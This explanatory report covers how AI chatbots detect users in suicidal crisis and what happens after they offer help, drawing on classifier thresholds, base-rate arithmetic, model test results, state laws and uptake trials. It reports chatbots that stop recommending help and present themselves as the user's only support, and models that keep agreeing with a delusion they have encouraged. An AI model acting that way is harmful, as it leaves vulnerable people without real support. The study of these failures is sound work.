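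How much a separate classifier adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the chat model. Suppose each misses 20 of every 100 people in trouble. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss about four of the same people, but if they miss exactly the same 20, the classifier adds nothing. In the audit of Ash, the chat model gave crisis resources in nearly all the conversations that the classifier had missed, so their errors were clearly different. But that audit covered suicidal thoughts and self-injury. When someone has a delusion, both systems may miss it because the person's account is confident and coherent.

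A team could make the classifier's errors less like the chatbot's by using a different model as the classifier, or by showing it the user's messages without the chatbot's replies. Leaving out the replies would keep the chatbot's agreement from influencing the classifier, but it would make short answers such as "yes, tonight" impossible to interpret. The team could run the classifier with and without the replies and review cases where the results differ.

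A persistent help button remains available whatever the chatbot says, but the conversation can still affect whether the user presses it. If the chatbot has repeatedly discouraged a user from talking to other people, that user may be less likely to choose "Talk to a person".

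## Deciding when the system should step in

Any system that steps in before the user asks will sometimes do so when the user doesn't need help. Its designers have to choose how likely a problem must be before the system steps in.

### From a message to a banner

Suppose the person in the late-night chat writes, "Everyone would sleep better if I stopped causing problems." In Claude, the chat model writes a reply, and a separate classifier checks whether the conversation calls for a banner.

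Anthropic wants Claude to reply with compassion and point the user to a helpline, a professional or someone they trust. To encourage this, it includes guidance on sensitive subjects in the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before each conversation. In training, it also rewards replies that fit people's recorded preferences and Anthropic's idea of Claude's character.

A classifier usually produces a score, and the product shows a banner when that score passes a threshold. Claude's banner lets the user chat with a trained person, call a helpline or open resources for their country. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis services in more than 170 countries. The banner may also link to a safety plan tool from the non-profit Koko. The tool takes about five minutes and receives nothing from the user's chats.

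Anthropic would rather show the banner to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. Users can dismiss it, and ignoring it doesn't hurt their account. But after the banner appears, it can't appear again for two hours, so a false alarm can keep it from showing when someone needs it. If a dark joke triggers the banner at 12:30 a.m., it won't return until about 2:30, and the person in the late-night chat was at their worst at 2:00. Until 2:30, any reminder has to come from the chat model's own replies.

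OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a similar arrangement, in which ChatGPT may show a small message such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in" when OpenAI's systems detect possible distress. The message gives quick access to a local helpline from ThroughLine's listings. The trigger can be something the user typed or a page open in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Browsing can reveal distress that a user never mentions to the chatbot, but using it as a trigger probably also causes false alarms for students and journalists who read about suicide for work.

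Human reviewers check conversations before more drastic steps are taken. In August 2025, a small team at OpenAI reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others and could refer imminent threats to the police. The company didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected those users directly to human support. OpenAI's staff now also check conversations before ChatGPT alerts a trusted contact.

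### How likely trouble must be

In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz described how to choose a threshold for stepping in, using the example of software that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in emails. His method weighs the benefit of acting when the user needs help against the harm of acting when they don't.

Let p be the probability that the user needs help. If they do, acting gains B compared with doing nothing. If they don't, acting costs C. On average, acting is worth:

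p × B − (1 − p) × C

Doing nothing is worth zero, so the system should act when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (C + B)

Suppose an unneeded banner does 1 unit of harm by irritating someone, and a needed one does 50 units of good. The system should then show the banner when the chance that someone needs it is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If the system shows 51 banners and one reaches somebody in trouble, the good done for that person equals the harm of irritating the other 50. Under these assumptions, Anthropic is right to prefer false alarms to misses, and the system should show the banner even to people who are very probably fine.

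An alert to a relative might also have a benefit of 50 when the user needs it, but an unneeded one could start a family argument or reveal something private. If that harm is 30, the threshold is 30 ÷ (30 + 50), or 37.5%. The same conversation can therefore justify a banner but fall far short of justifying an alert.

These values are invented, and the results depend on them. B must be an average over everyone in trouble, including people who close the banner at once. If only one in ten of them benefits, B falls from 50 to 5 and the banner's threshold rises to about 17%. Only a small share of Wysa's users called a helpline, which is a reason not to assume that B is large.

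The formula also assumes that an alert helps people who are in trouble. In the late-night chat, the relative might be the partner the user has just fought with. A team should include such cases when estimating B, even though some of them will count as harm.

A classifier's score isn't necessarily a probability. A score of 0.02 justifies a banner only if about 2% of conversations with that score involve someone in trouble. At that rate, clinicians who read 500 of those conversations should expect to find about ten such cases, but chance alone could easily make it five or fifteen, so checking a low threshold requires reading many conversations.

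### When it is better to ask

The system can also ask the user before it alerts anyone, as Wysa's app does before it opens its SOS pathway. Suppose asking the question has a downside of 1 unit, 60% of people in trouble answer "yes", and nobody else does. The system sends the alert only after a "yes", so asking is worth 0.6 × 50 × p − 1, or 30p − 1. Sending the alert without asking is worth 80p − 30. The table shows which choice is best.

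| Probability that the user is in trouble | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 3.3% | Don't ask or alert |
| 3.3% to 58% | Ask, and alert only after a "yes" |
| Above 58% | Alert without asking |

If the system can ask a question first, it needs stronger evidence to send an alert immediately, so the threshold for an immediate alert rises from 37.5% to 58%. But asking is less useful when people don't answer honestly. If just 20% of people in trouble say "yes", asking is the best choice only between 10% and 41%.

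Asking users before showing them a banner makes little sense under the same assumptions. The question interrupts them about as much as the banner would, and some people who need the helpline number will answer "no" and never see it.

### How evidence builds up in a conversation

In a long decline, no single message may pass the threshold, so the detector has to combine several. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a theory that people may come to want to die when they feel both that they are a burden and that they don't belong. The late-night messages about causing problems for everyone fit the first feeling, but many people who say such things are not suicidal.

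One way to combine the evidence is to start with the odds that a person is in trouble (the probability that they are, divided by the probability that they are not). Each new sign multiplies the odds by how many times as common it is among people in trouble as among everyone else. The table starts from OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% and uses invented multipliers.

| What the person writes | Multiplier | Probability of trouble |
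|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual yet | None | 0.15% |
| They are a burden on everyone | 20 | 2.9% |
| They feel cut off from other people | 5 | 13% |
| They won't be around next week | 12 | 64% |

Under the thresholds above, the first sign justifies a banner and the second justifies a question. The third would justify sending an alert without asking first, if the system had permission to send one.

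The calculation goes wrong if the detector counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a user who is only miserable about work says three times that they are a burden. If the detector multiplies the odds by 20 each time, the probability reaches 92%, although the second and third remarks add little evidence. Such a detector would rate long conversations as dangerous because people repeat themselves in them.

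Multipliers from clinical research may also be wrong for chatbot users. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to be a burden. If that feeling is common among people who confide in chatbots, it is weaker evidence of danger among them than among other people.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warned that these figures might change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed.

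In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products. If the October 2025 estimate still holds and applies to all of them, 1.8 million people show these explicit signs each week. The table assumes a detector with 90% sensitivity and compares two levels of specificity. These accuracy figures are assumptions, not measurements of OpenAI's detector.

| Weekly result | Specificity of 99% | Specificity of 99.9% |
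|---|---|---|
| People in trouble, flagged | 1.62 million | 1.62 million |
| People in trouble, missed | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Other people, flagged | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 57% |

A detector that correctly ignores 99% of the people who are fine is still wrong in about seven of every eight flags, because it checks so many people who are fine. Catching everyone in trouble would raise the share of flags that are correct (the positive predictive value) only from 12% to 13%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 57%. If 5% of an app's users were in trouble, the original detector would reach about 83% without either improvement.

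OpenAI says it accepts some false positives in order to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, and it compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

A positive predictive value of 12% is well above the 2% threshold for showing a banner but far below the 37.5% threshold for alerting relatives. At 57%, the average alert would do more good than harm under the values used earlier, but many individual alerts can still fall below the threshold. For example, if half the flags have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 24% chance, the average is 57%, but the weaker half doesn't justify an alert. The team should therefore apply the threshold to each conversation rather than to the detector's overall record.

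Human review can remove false alarms, but the less specific detector would produce 13.6 million flags a week. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 11,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Review is practical only if an earlier step narrows the flags to the most serious ones, and reviewers will never see the cases that step leaves out.

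### How the definition of trouble changes the results

The share of users counted as in trouble depends heavily on the definition used. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises a study in which McBain and colleagues used a language model to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection. Mental health conversations made up 0.21% of the total when the definition required a real person seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as much, when it included any mental health content.

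The study is newer than OpenAI's estimate but doesn't replace it. It counted conversations about mental health, not users with signs of suicidal intent, and the people in it had chosen to make their chats public, which someone in a crisis may be less willing to do.

A broader definition also makes a detector look better, so a published accuracy figure means little without the definition behind it. Suppose a company counts milder distress as trouble, so that 1.5% of users qualify instead of 0.15%. If the detector's sensitivity stays at 90% and its specificity at 99%, its positive predictive value rises from 12% to 58%. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it about as much, but with the broader definition the banner would reach the same people as before, and only the name for their condition would change.

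McBain and colleagues checked their classifier against 370 hand-coded conversations. Its sensitivity was 87%, its specificity 95% and its positive predictive value 67%. These figures imply that about one in ten of the hand-coded conversations counted as mental health, a far larger share than in the full collection under either definition.

The 95% figure can't hold across the whole collection, because wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary conversations would produce about 31,000 false alarms, slightly more than the 30,400 conversations the classifier flagged in total under the broad definition. The classifier was presumably more accurate on everyday requests for recipes or code than on the hand-coded sample. Even so, a few hundred conversations are too few to establish how often a detector will be wrong at scale. To be reasonably sure that a false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a team would have to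 test about 3,000 harmless conversations and get no false alarms.

### What counts as a correct warning

People disagree about whether a warning was correct even when they know the person well. Saltz and Leibowicz report a debate among clinicians about whether to assign levels of suicide risk at all. Such labels can miss people who hide their thoughts, and they can harm someone who has already calmed down if the mental health system still treats them as high risk.

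Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, reportedly estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide within the next couple of years. If "in trouble" meant "will die by suicide within two years", even a specialist's high-risk label would justify a banner but not an alert to a relative. Most people would use a wider definition, since someone planning suicide needs help whether or not they would have died. But a detector that identifies distress accurately still can't predict who will act on it.

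False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate. The formula treats each banner as a separate event, but a user who has dismissed ten irrelevant banners may dismiss the eleventh without reading it. Each unneeded banner therefore irritates the user and can also make later banners less useful. A team that starts with a threshold of 2% should check whether people keep opening the helpline page after seeing the banner several times. If they stop, the threshold is probably too low.

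### How well chat models respond

Companies publish more about the quality of their models' replies than about the accuracy of their detectors. In December 2025, Anthropic reported three tests of Claude's replies to people discussing suicide or self-harm, which it ran without Claude's usual system prompt. The table gives the share of appropriate replies.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
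|---|---|---|---|
| A single message that shows clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several messages | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| A real conversation that an older model had begun | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The models score almost the same on single messages but differ widely in longer exchanges. A company that tested only single messages would have concluded that Opus 4.1 was nearly as safe as its successor.

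In the third test, the model continued conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, reading the older model's replies as its own. This makes it harder to change direction, for much the same reason that a chat model may keep supporting a delusion it has already encouraged. When Anthropic used this method to test for excessive agreement, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time. That test used a broad set of older conversations not filtered for bad replies, so it doesn't show how often the model would fail someone with a delusion.

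Newer models haven't improved steadily. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the models responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. Updates to the system prompt in its own app largely fixed them. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in longer conversations, but that its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable when the aim was to reduce harm. Anthropic also found that the later Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models did. The Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 results cover safety tests in general, not only those on suicide and self-harm.

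All three cards say that the system prompt in Anthropic's app improves the model's behaviour. Another company that builds a product on the same model has to write its own system prompt, and it shouldn't assume that its users will get replies as good as those in Anthropic's app.

OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its updated GPT-5 gave compliant replies 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a smaller gain, from 87.4% to 93.3%, on other tests about self-harm intent. Clinicians who rated replies on sensitive subjects for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a difference of a few percentage points between two models may partly reflect whose judgement the test used.

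OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that come closer to the late-night chat. The user's intent in these conversations is typically not clear from any single message, but it can become clear from the whole exchange. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs across conversations, and reported significant gains on all of them with the safeguard. Safety context might recognise a decline that takes place over several evenings, but it could also let one bad night affect how the system interprets a joke two months later.

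### A good reply is not the same as detection

Someone who writes that they have given their dog to their sister, paid off their debts and feel calm at last may be preparing to die. A chat model might miss this and congratulate them on getting organised, in a reply that is friendly and contains nothing harmful.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on challenging prompts mainly measure whether the reply or action breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so a harmless reply that misses the danger could pass. OpenAI's separate tests with implicit signs of danger are more useful here because they require the model to recognise it.

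Conversely, a model may recognise suicidal thoughts but respond with a lecture that makes the person leave. The detection was correct, but the reply would fail a test of appropriateness. A separate classifier can partly make up for a bad reply by showing a banner, and a good reply can partly make up for a missing banner, as in the audit of Ash. A team needs to score detection and the reply separately to find out which has failed.

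For the same reason, Opus 4.5's 98.6% doesn't measure its sensitivity among real users. Anthropic wrote the single messages for the test and already knew which ones showed clear risk. The figure also doesn't measure how well the classifier behind Claude's banner works, because the test didn't include it.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on these subjects, or about one in 1,300. This rate misses some false alarms, because a model can answer a question about suicide prevention research in full and still add a helpline number that the researcher doesn't need. To measure false alarms, a company would have to count unneeded referrals and banners as well as refusals.

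### What state laws require of detection

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that eleven US states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), every companion chatbot law enacted by then requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Georgia and Washington also include self-harm related to eating disorders, while Connecticut and Rhode Island include threats to other people.

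The laws differ in how they describe detection. The table draws on the statutes in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026). For Washington's law, it uses the summary in Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

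| State | In force | Standard for detection | When the user must get a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | "Reasonable efforts" | When the system detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| California | 2026 | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts | When the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Oregon | January 2027 | "Evidence-based methods" | When the user expresses suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent |
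| Washington | January 2027 | "Reasonable methods" | As part of the company's procedure for such expressions |

In New York, a company's duty to refer a user begins when its system detects the problem. A company that makes reasonable efforts and still misses someone has probably complied. California's SB 243 bases the referral on what the user expresses, and mentions detection only in its section on annual reports. A user whose message the detector missed could argue that the company owed them a referral anyway. The company could reply that the law requires it to maintain a procedure, not to catch every message.

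Oregon's law is the most explicit about detection. A company can't offer an AI companion there without a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts in what users write. It must refer users who express such thoughts to the national 988 crisis line, with contact details and a link, though it may refer those under 25 to a youth line instead. It must also plan a further response for users who keep expressing such thoughts after the referral.

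But Oregon's law covers fewer products than California's. Its definition applies to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. The late-night chat began with a request for help wording an apology, and a general assistant that only answers such requests may fall outside the law.

The California, New York and Oregon statutes don't set a minimum sensitivity or a maximum number of false alarms. They refer to what users express, so they cover an explicit statement more clearly than a slow decline. "I'm tired of causing problems for everyone" may or may not count as an expression of suicidal thoughts. A persistent help button wouldn't be enough by itself in any of the three states, because the company must also respond to what the user writes.

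California's newer law, SB 1119, requires a more serious response to detection when the user is a child. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could be liable if they fail to act. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report that found ChatGPT's safeguards hadn't worked as parents would expect. But a company that lowers its detection threshold to miss fewer cases will also alert more parents whose children are fine.

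The penalties push companies in the same direction. Users who suffer harm can sue for at least $1,000 per violation in California and Oregon, and Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* puts New York's civil penalties at up to $15,000 a day. These laws penalise failures to refer people, not unneeded referrals. If a company expects a missed referral to cost $1,000 and an irritated user to cost ten cents, the formula gives a threshold of about one in 10,000. That is lower than the share of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company would save money by showing the banner to almost everyone, even if users then learned to ignore it.

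## What happens after help is offered

An offer of help does some good only if the person sees it, accepts it, reaches someone and gets something useful from the contact. People drop out at every step, and the reasons depend partly on whether the user or the model started the process.

| Step | When the user presses a help control | When the system offers help first |
|---|---|---|
| Offer seen | The user never notices the control | The user closes the banner without reading it |
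| Offer accepted | The user backs out on learning who will answer | The user hadn't asked for help and declines it |
| Contact made | The line is busy or closed, or the transfer fails | The user has to leave the chat to call, and puts it off |
| Person helped | The person who answers can't solve the problem | The same, and the user may not have wanted to talk |

People who press a help button have usually accepted help already, so many of those who drop out later do so because of queues and failed transfers, which a company can fix. When the model shows a banner offering help, the hardest step is probably getting the user to accept it. In Wysa's app, where the AI started most of the interventions, only 2.4% of users in crisis called a helpline.

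### From an advertisement to a phone call

*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) reports on an advertisement shown for 16 days in late 2019 to people in the United States who searched Google for terms related to suicide. The advertisement led to a page with a link to the national suicide hotline. Google showed the advertisement 16,505 times, people clicked on it 664 times, and 101 calls followed, or about 40 clicks and six calls for every 1,000 times it was shown.

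Most of the drop-off happened before the click. Some of it was harmless, since not everyone who searches for these terms is in danger, and Google may already have shown a banner with the hotline's number. The figures also count each time an advertisement was shown, so one person who searched five times could be counted five times.

In a second campaign, in Australia in 2022, the researchers compared types of search. High-risk searchers, who typed phrases such as "I want to die", clicked 3.5% of the time, compared with 5.1% for people searching about milder distress, such as loneliness or debt, and 6.3% for people already looking for help. This fits the research on help negation. But among those who clicked, 31% of high-risk searchers engaged with the site, compared with 22% of those in milder distress. The researchers counted actions such as opening the list of support services or staying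 for more than two minutes as engagement. The comparison is rough because the high-risk group made only 118 clicks, but it suggests that the people in most danger, though less likely to click, were no less likely to engage once they reached the site.

The last step looks more encouraging. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. Several compared callers before and after they spoke to a counsellor, but people tend to call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway. Still, if calls help even moderately, getting more people to call would do a lot of good.

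### What chatbots do when the user says no

Many people will turn down the first offer, so the chatbot's next reply matters. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested these replies in September 2026 with 17 chatbots from eight companies. They ran 150 scripted conversations with each chatbot, or 2,550 in all.

Every conversation opened with a statement of suicidal thoughts at one of three levels: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the script sent a refusal, beginning with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". If the next reply still contained a recommendation, the script sent another refusal, up to ten times. It then changed the subject to medieval history for ten more messages, to test whether the chatbot would return to the suicidal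 thoughts unprompted.

In 99.7% of conversations, the first reply recommended outside help, and nearly all of those recommendations named a specific service. A test of only the first reply would have found almost no difference between the chatbots, but they diverged after the first refusal. Persistence is the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending help. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average, at 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest, at 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

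The table shows six of the chatbots, from the most to the least persistent.

| Chatbot | Conversations with a referral after all ten refusals | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about the user's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 78.7% | 97.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.7% | 97.0% |
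| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have similar results in the first column, but Claude brought up outside help again in three-quarters of conversations and DeepSeek almost never did. The script moved on after the first reply that contained no referral, so a chatbot that would have returned to the helpline after one reply spent listening got the same persistence score as one that would never have mentioned it again.

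The researchers compared an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and the newer one persisted less in all five. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. It was already close to zero in the Claude pairs, and it stayed near the maximum in Gemini Flash. Results on the second measure were mixed. After the change of subject, two of the five newer versions returned to the referral more often than their predecessors, and three did so less often. Nepal and colleagues can't explain the fall in persistence. A company may have trained its model to repeat suggestions less, which users would probably welcome in most other conversations.

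After a statement of intent, chatbots kept recommending help for only 1.26 more refusals than after a passive wish to be dead, after adjustment for differences between chatbots. They returned to the subject later in 68% of conversations that included a statement of intent, compared with 40% of those with a passive wish.

### Why neither giving up nor repeating the number is enough

In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers for the United States and Britain. When the user declined, it replied that it was there and wasn't going anywhere. It asked about the user's safety but said nothing more about outside help. The reply is kind and respects the user's request, but it leaves a suicidal person with software as their only support. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped recommending help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (correlation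 −0.80).

Gemini 3.7 Flash, by contrast, almost always kept recommending help, but it offered to continue the conversation in just 0.7% of its replies to refusals and rarely asked whether the user was safe. Someone who has refused help nine times is unlikely to accept it after reading the same sentence a tenth time, and may close the app.

Training for people such as teachers, who may be the first to hear about suicidal thoughts, teaches them to find out why the person is unwilling to seek help and to work on that. The script gave the chatbots many chances to ask about this, with lines such as "No one has or will understand me" and "Talking to someone else isn't going to fix this". A friend would probably ask what happened the last time the person tried. The chatbots asked what stood in the way in only 173 (2.0%) of the 8,818 replies in which they urged outside help.

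No chatbot in the study combined persistence, attention to safety, openness about its limits and curiosity about the user's reasons. Nepal and colleagues don't say how many times a chatbot should offer help, because nobody has tested which kind of reply leads more people to get it.

Their study can't answer that question either, because it involved no real users. The scripted user had no age or history and never relented, whereas a real one might explain the refusal or give in. The researchers also tested the models directly, without the system prompts, classifiers and banners that companies add to their apps. In Anthropic's own app, a banner with a helpline might appear beside a reply that doesn't mention one. The figures are best read as showing how these models would behave in another company's product if that company added nothing to them.

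A language model coded the replies. The researchers compared its codes for content, such as questions about safety, with one person's codes on 100 replies, and the two agreed on 91% of judgements. Two models independently judged whether a reply contained a referral and agreed 98.6% of the time, so the persistence scores are more reliable than the 2.0% figure.

### What people did after talking to a chatbot

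None of the 53 people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline after the crisis conversation they described, including those whose chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One respondent, frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep without calling.

But 60% took a step that research supports for coping with a crisis. After the conversation, 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One respondent called the chatbot a bridge because it had calmed them enough to phone their regular therapist in the morning. A company that counted only helpline calls would have recorded all of these conversations as failures.

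The respondents recalled one memorable conversation, and almost 80% had been satisfied with it, so people with worse experiences may be missing from the sample. Only four had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have phoned a therapist or a friend anyway.

Ajmani and colleagues propose judging success differently, by whether the conversation leaves the user more ready to take a positive step and less likely to take a harmful one. They draw on a psychological model in which people contemplate a change, prepare for it, and then act. They argue that someone who confides in a chatbot is already contemplating getting help, and that offering a helpline number skips the preparation. The chatbot could instead help them choose one person to contact and work out what to say.

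In the late-night chat, which began with the user's fight with their partner, the chatbot could ask who else the user trusts, help write that person a two-line message, and ask whether the user will be safe until morning. If the user says no, there is no time for preparation, and the researchers accept that such conversations may not suit someone who needs help immediately.

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the survey, make a related argument in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*. They see the bare referral as a way for companies to limit their liability. They want chatbots to stay engaged before and during a referral, and suggest letting users practise a crisis line call. They still want the chatbot to recommend emergency care when it is warranted, even if the user pushes back. Several of them worked for Microsoft,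 which makes the chatbot Copilot. The paper suggests legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines, which would benefit Microsoft, but this doesn't make the criticism of bare referrals wrong.

Readiness is hard to observe, which limits its value as a measure. A user may say "I'll call someone tomorrow" just to end the subject. To find out whether they called, the company would have to ask them later or collect information from outside the chat, which many users wouldn't want.

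### Trials that tried to raise uptake

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether asking people about obstacles to using crisis services makes them more likely to use those services. The trial took place in Koko, then a peer-support app where users posted about their problems and others replied. Software randomly assigned new users to one of two versions of the app. Classifiers later identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators judging uncertain cases.

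All of them saw a list of crisis services, and the control group saw nothing more. The app asked the other group, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Only 21.8% chose "very likely". The rest saw a menu of possible reasons for not using the services and could tap on each for a short answer. The most common choices were "I just want to chat" (53.1%), not wanting the police to come (42.5%) and having thoughts that were too intense (30.7%). Someone worried about the police learned that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

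Some hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had used any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group that got the questions said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. At that rate, the app would have to question 11 people for one more to use a service. But only 41.3% of participants answered. If everyone who didn't answer had used nothing, the figures would fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, and the app would have to question 23 people. The answers were also self-reported, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko.

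A newer trial, reported in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024), had less hopeful results. It enrolled 1,222 visitors to the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. All had scored high on a test for suicidal thoughts and said they weren't very likely to contact the helpline. Each person chose their main reason for not contacting it from a list. One group then read a message addressing that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the other read the site's standard advice.

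Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those with the tailored message followed the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those with the standard advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored message did raise people's stated likelihood of making contact later, from an average of 2.55 to 2.78 on a five-point scale. Asking people how ready they are may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will act. Some may have called later, but the researchers couldn't check because the helpline is anonymous.

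The two results may not conflict. The Koko trial compared people who got both the questions and the information with people who got neither. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to name their reason, and only the information differed. If most of the benefit comes from being asked, the first trial would find an effect and the second would not. Two other findings fit this explanation. On Koko, people who read more of the answers were no likelier to use a service than people who read fewer. And about a third of both Dutch groups followed the link, although fewer than 10% of people who take the test normally go on to the helpline's contact page. That last comparison is rough, because the trial's participants were volunteers and its final screen offered only two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". To confirm or rule out this explanation, a trial would need a third group that gets the question but no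 information.

The trials also differed in how they handled people who thought they weren't ill enough to need help. In the Dutch trial, this was the most common reason for not seeking help, and the tailored message addressed it. Jaroszewski and colleagues left this reason off their menu because the app couldn't know whether the person was mistaken, and contradicting them might have felt dismissive. Unlike a menu, a chatbot can ask the person what "serious enough" would look like.

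In another randomised test, Cohen and colleagues, including the same Koko co-founder, placed a brief intervention inside social media. Ajmani and colleagues cite the test as evidence that few people use a hotline that a platform shows them regardless of their situation.

Search engines have for years shown helpline notices to people who search about suicide. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, examined searches from the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan in 2016 and 2017. Google showed notices in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the United States and Britain. In Taiwan, 76% of Google users who had searched about suicide did so again, compared with 80% of Bing users, who saw no notices. That difference could have been due to chance. The notices weren't linked to more searches for suicide methods, so they appear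 to do no harm.

This was an observational study, and its search data couldn't show whether people read the number on the screen and dialled it, which is the outcome that matters most. Only the share of prevention pages among the ordinary results was associated with later searches for prevention information. Cheng and Yom-Tov recommend keeping the notices and ranking prevention pages higher.

### Referral or live handoff

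After a referral, the user has to open another site or dial a number, wait, and explain everything again to a stranger. In a live handoff, the counsellor joins the conversation before the chatbot leaves it, having read whatever the user agreed to share. The user only has to say yes and keep typing. No trial seems to have compared referrals with live handoffs for chatbot users in distress.

The closest evidence comes from help given by human volunteers. Gutman (2026), in *Young People's Perceptions of Signposting in a Digital Mental Health Helpline*, surveyed 296 users of The Mix, a British charity for people under 25, about 872 recommendations of other services. Recommendations worked best in live webchat. Compared with webchat users, people who had written through a contact form had about four times the odds of only planning to use a recommendation, rather than having used it and found it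 useful, and about five times the odds of not planning to use it.

Users chose their own channel, so those who picked webchat may have been more willing to act from the start. Their comments suggest one reason the conversation mattered. People valued recommendations that came with emotional support, and some felt pushed away when the support seemed like a lead-in to a referral. One user was "struggling to get through the list" of services. Another wanted the volunteer to "contact the other agency with you", and a third suggested that the charity make the referral itself, because a confused person may never get round to making contact.

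These last two requests are close to a live handoff. Fewer people may accept a live handoff than a referral, since people at risk are divided over being connected to a human at once. A team can work out how much lower acceptance could be before the handoff connects no more people than a referral. Suppose 1,000 people in trouble see an offer. If 20% accept a referral and 30% of those get through to someone, 60 people make contact. If 90% of those who accept a live handoff reach a counsellor, 67 people, or about 7%, would need to accept to match that. If only half get through because there are too few counsellors, 12% would need to accept.

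These rates are invented, but a company could measure its own. It could also avoid the choice by offering the handoff first and the referral only to people who decline, since someone who doesn't want to talk to anyone tonight may still be willing to save a number or open a text chat tomorrow.

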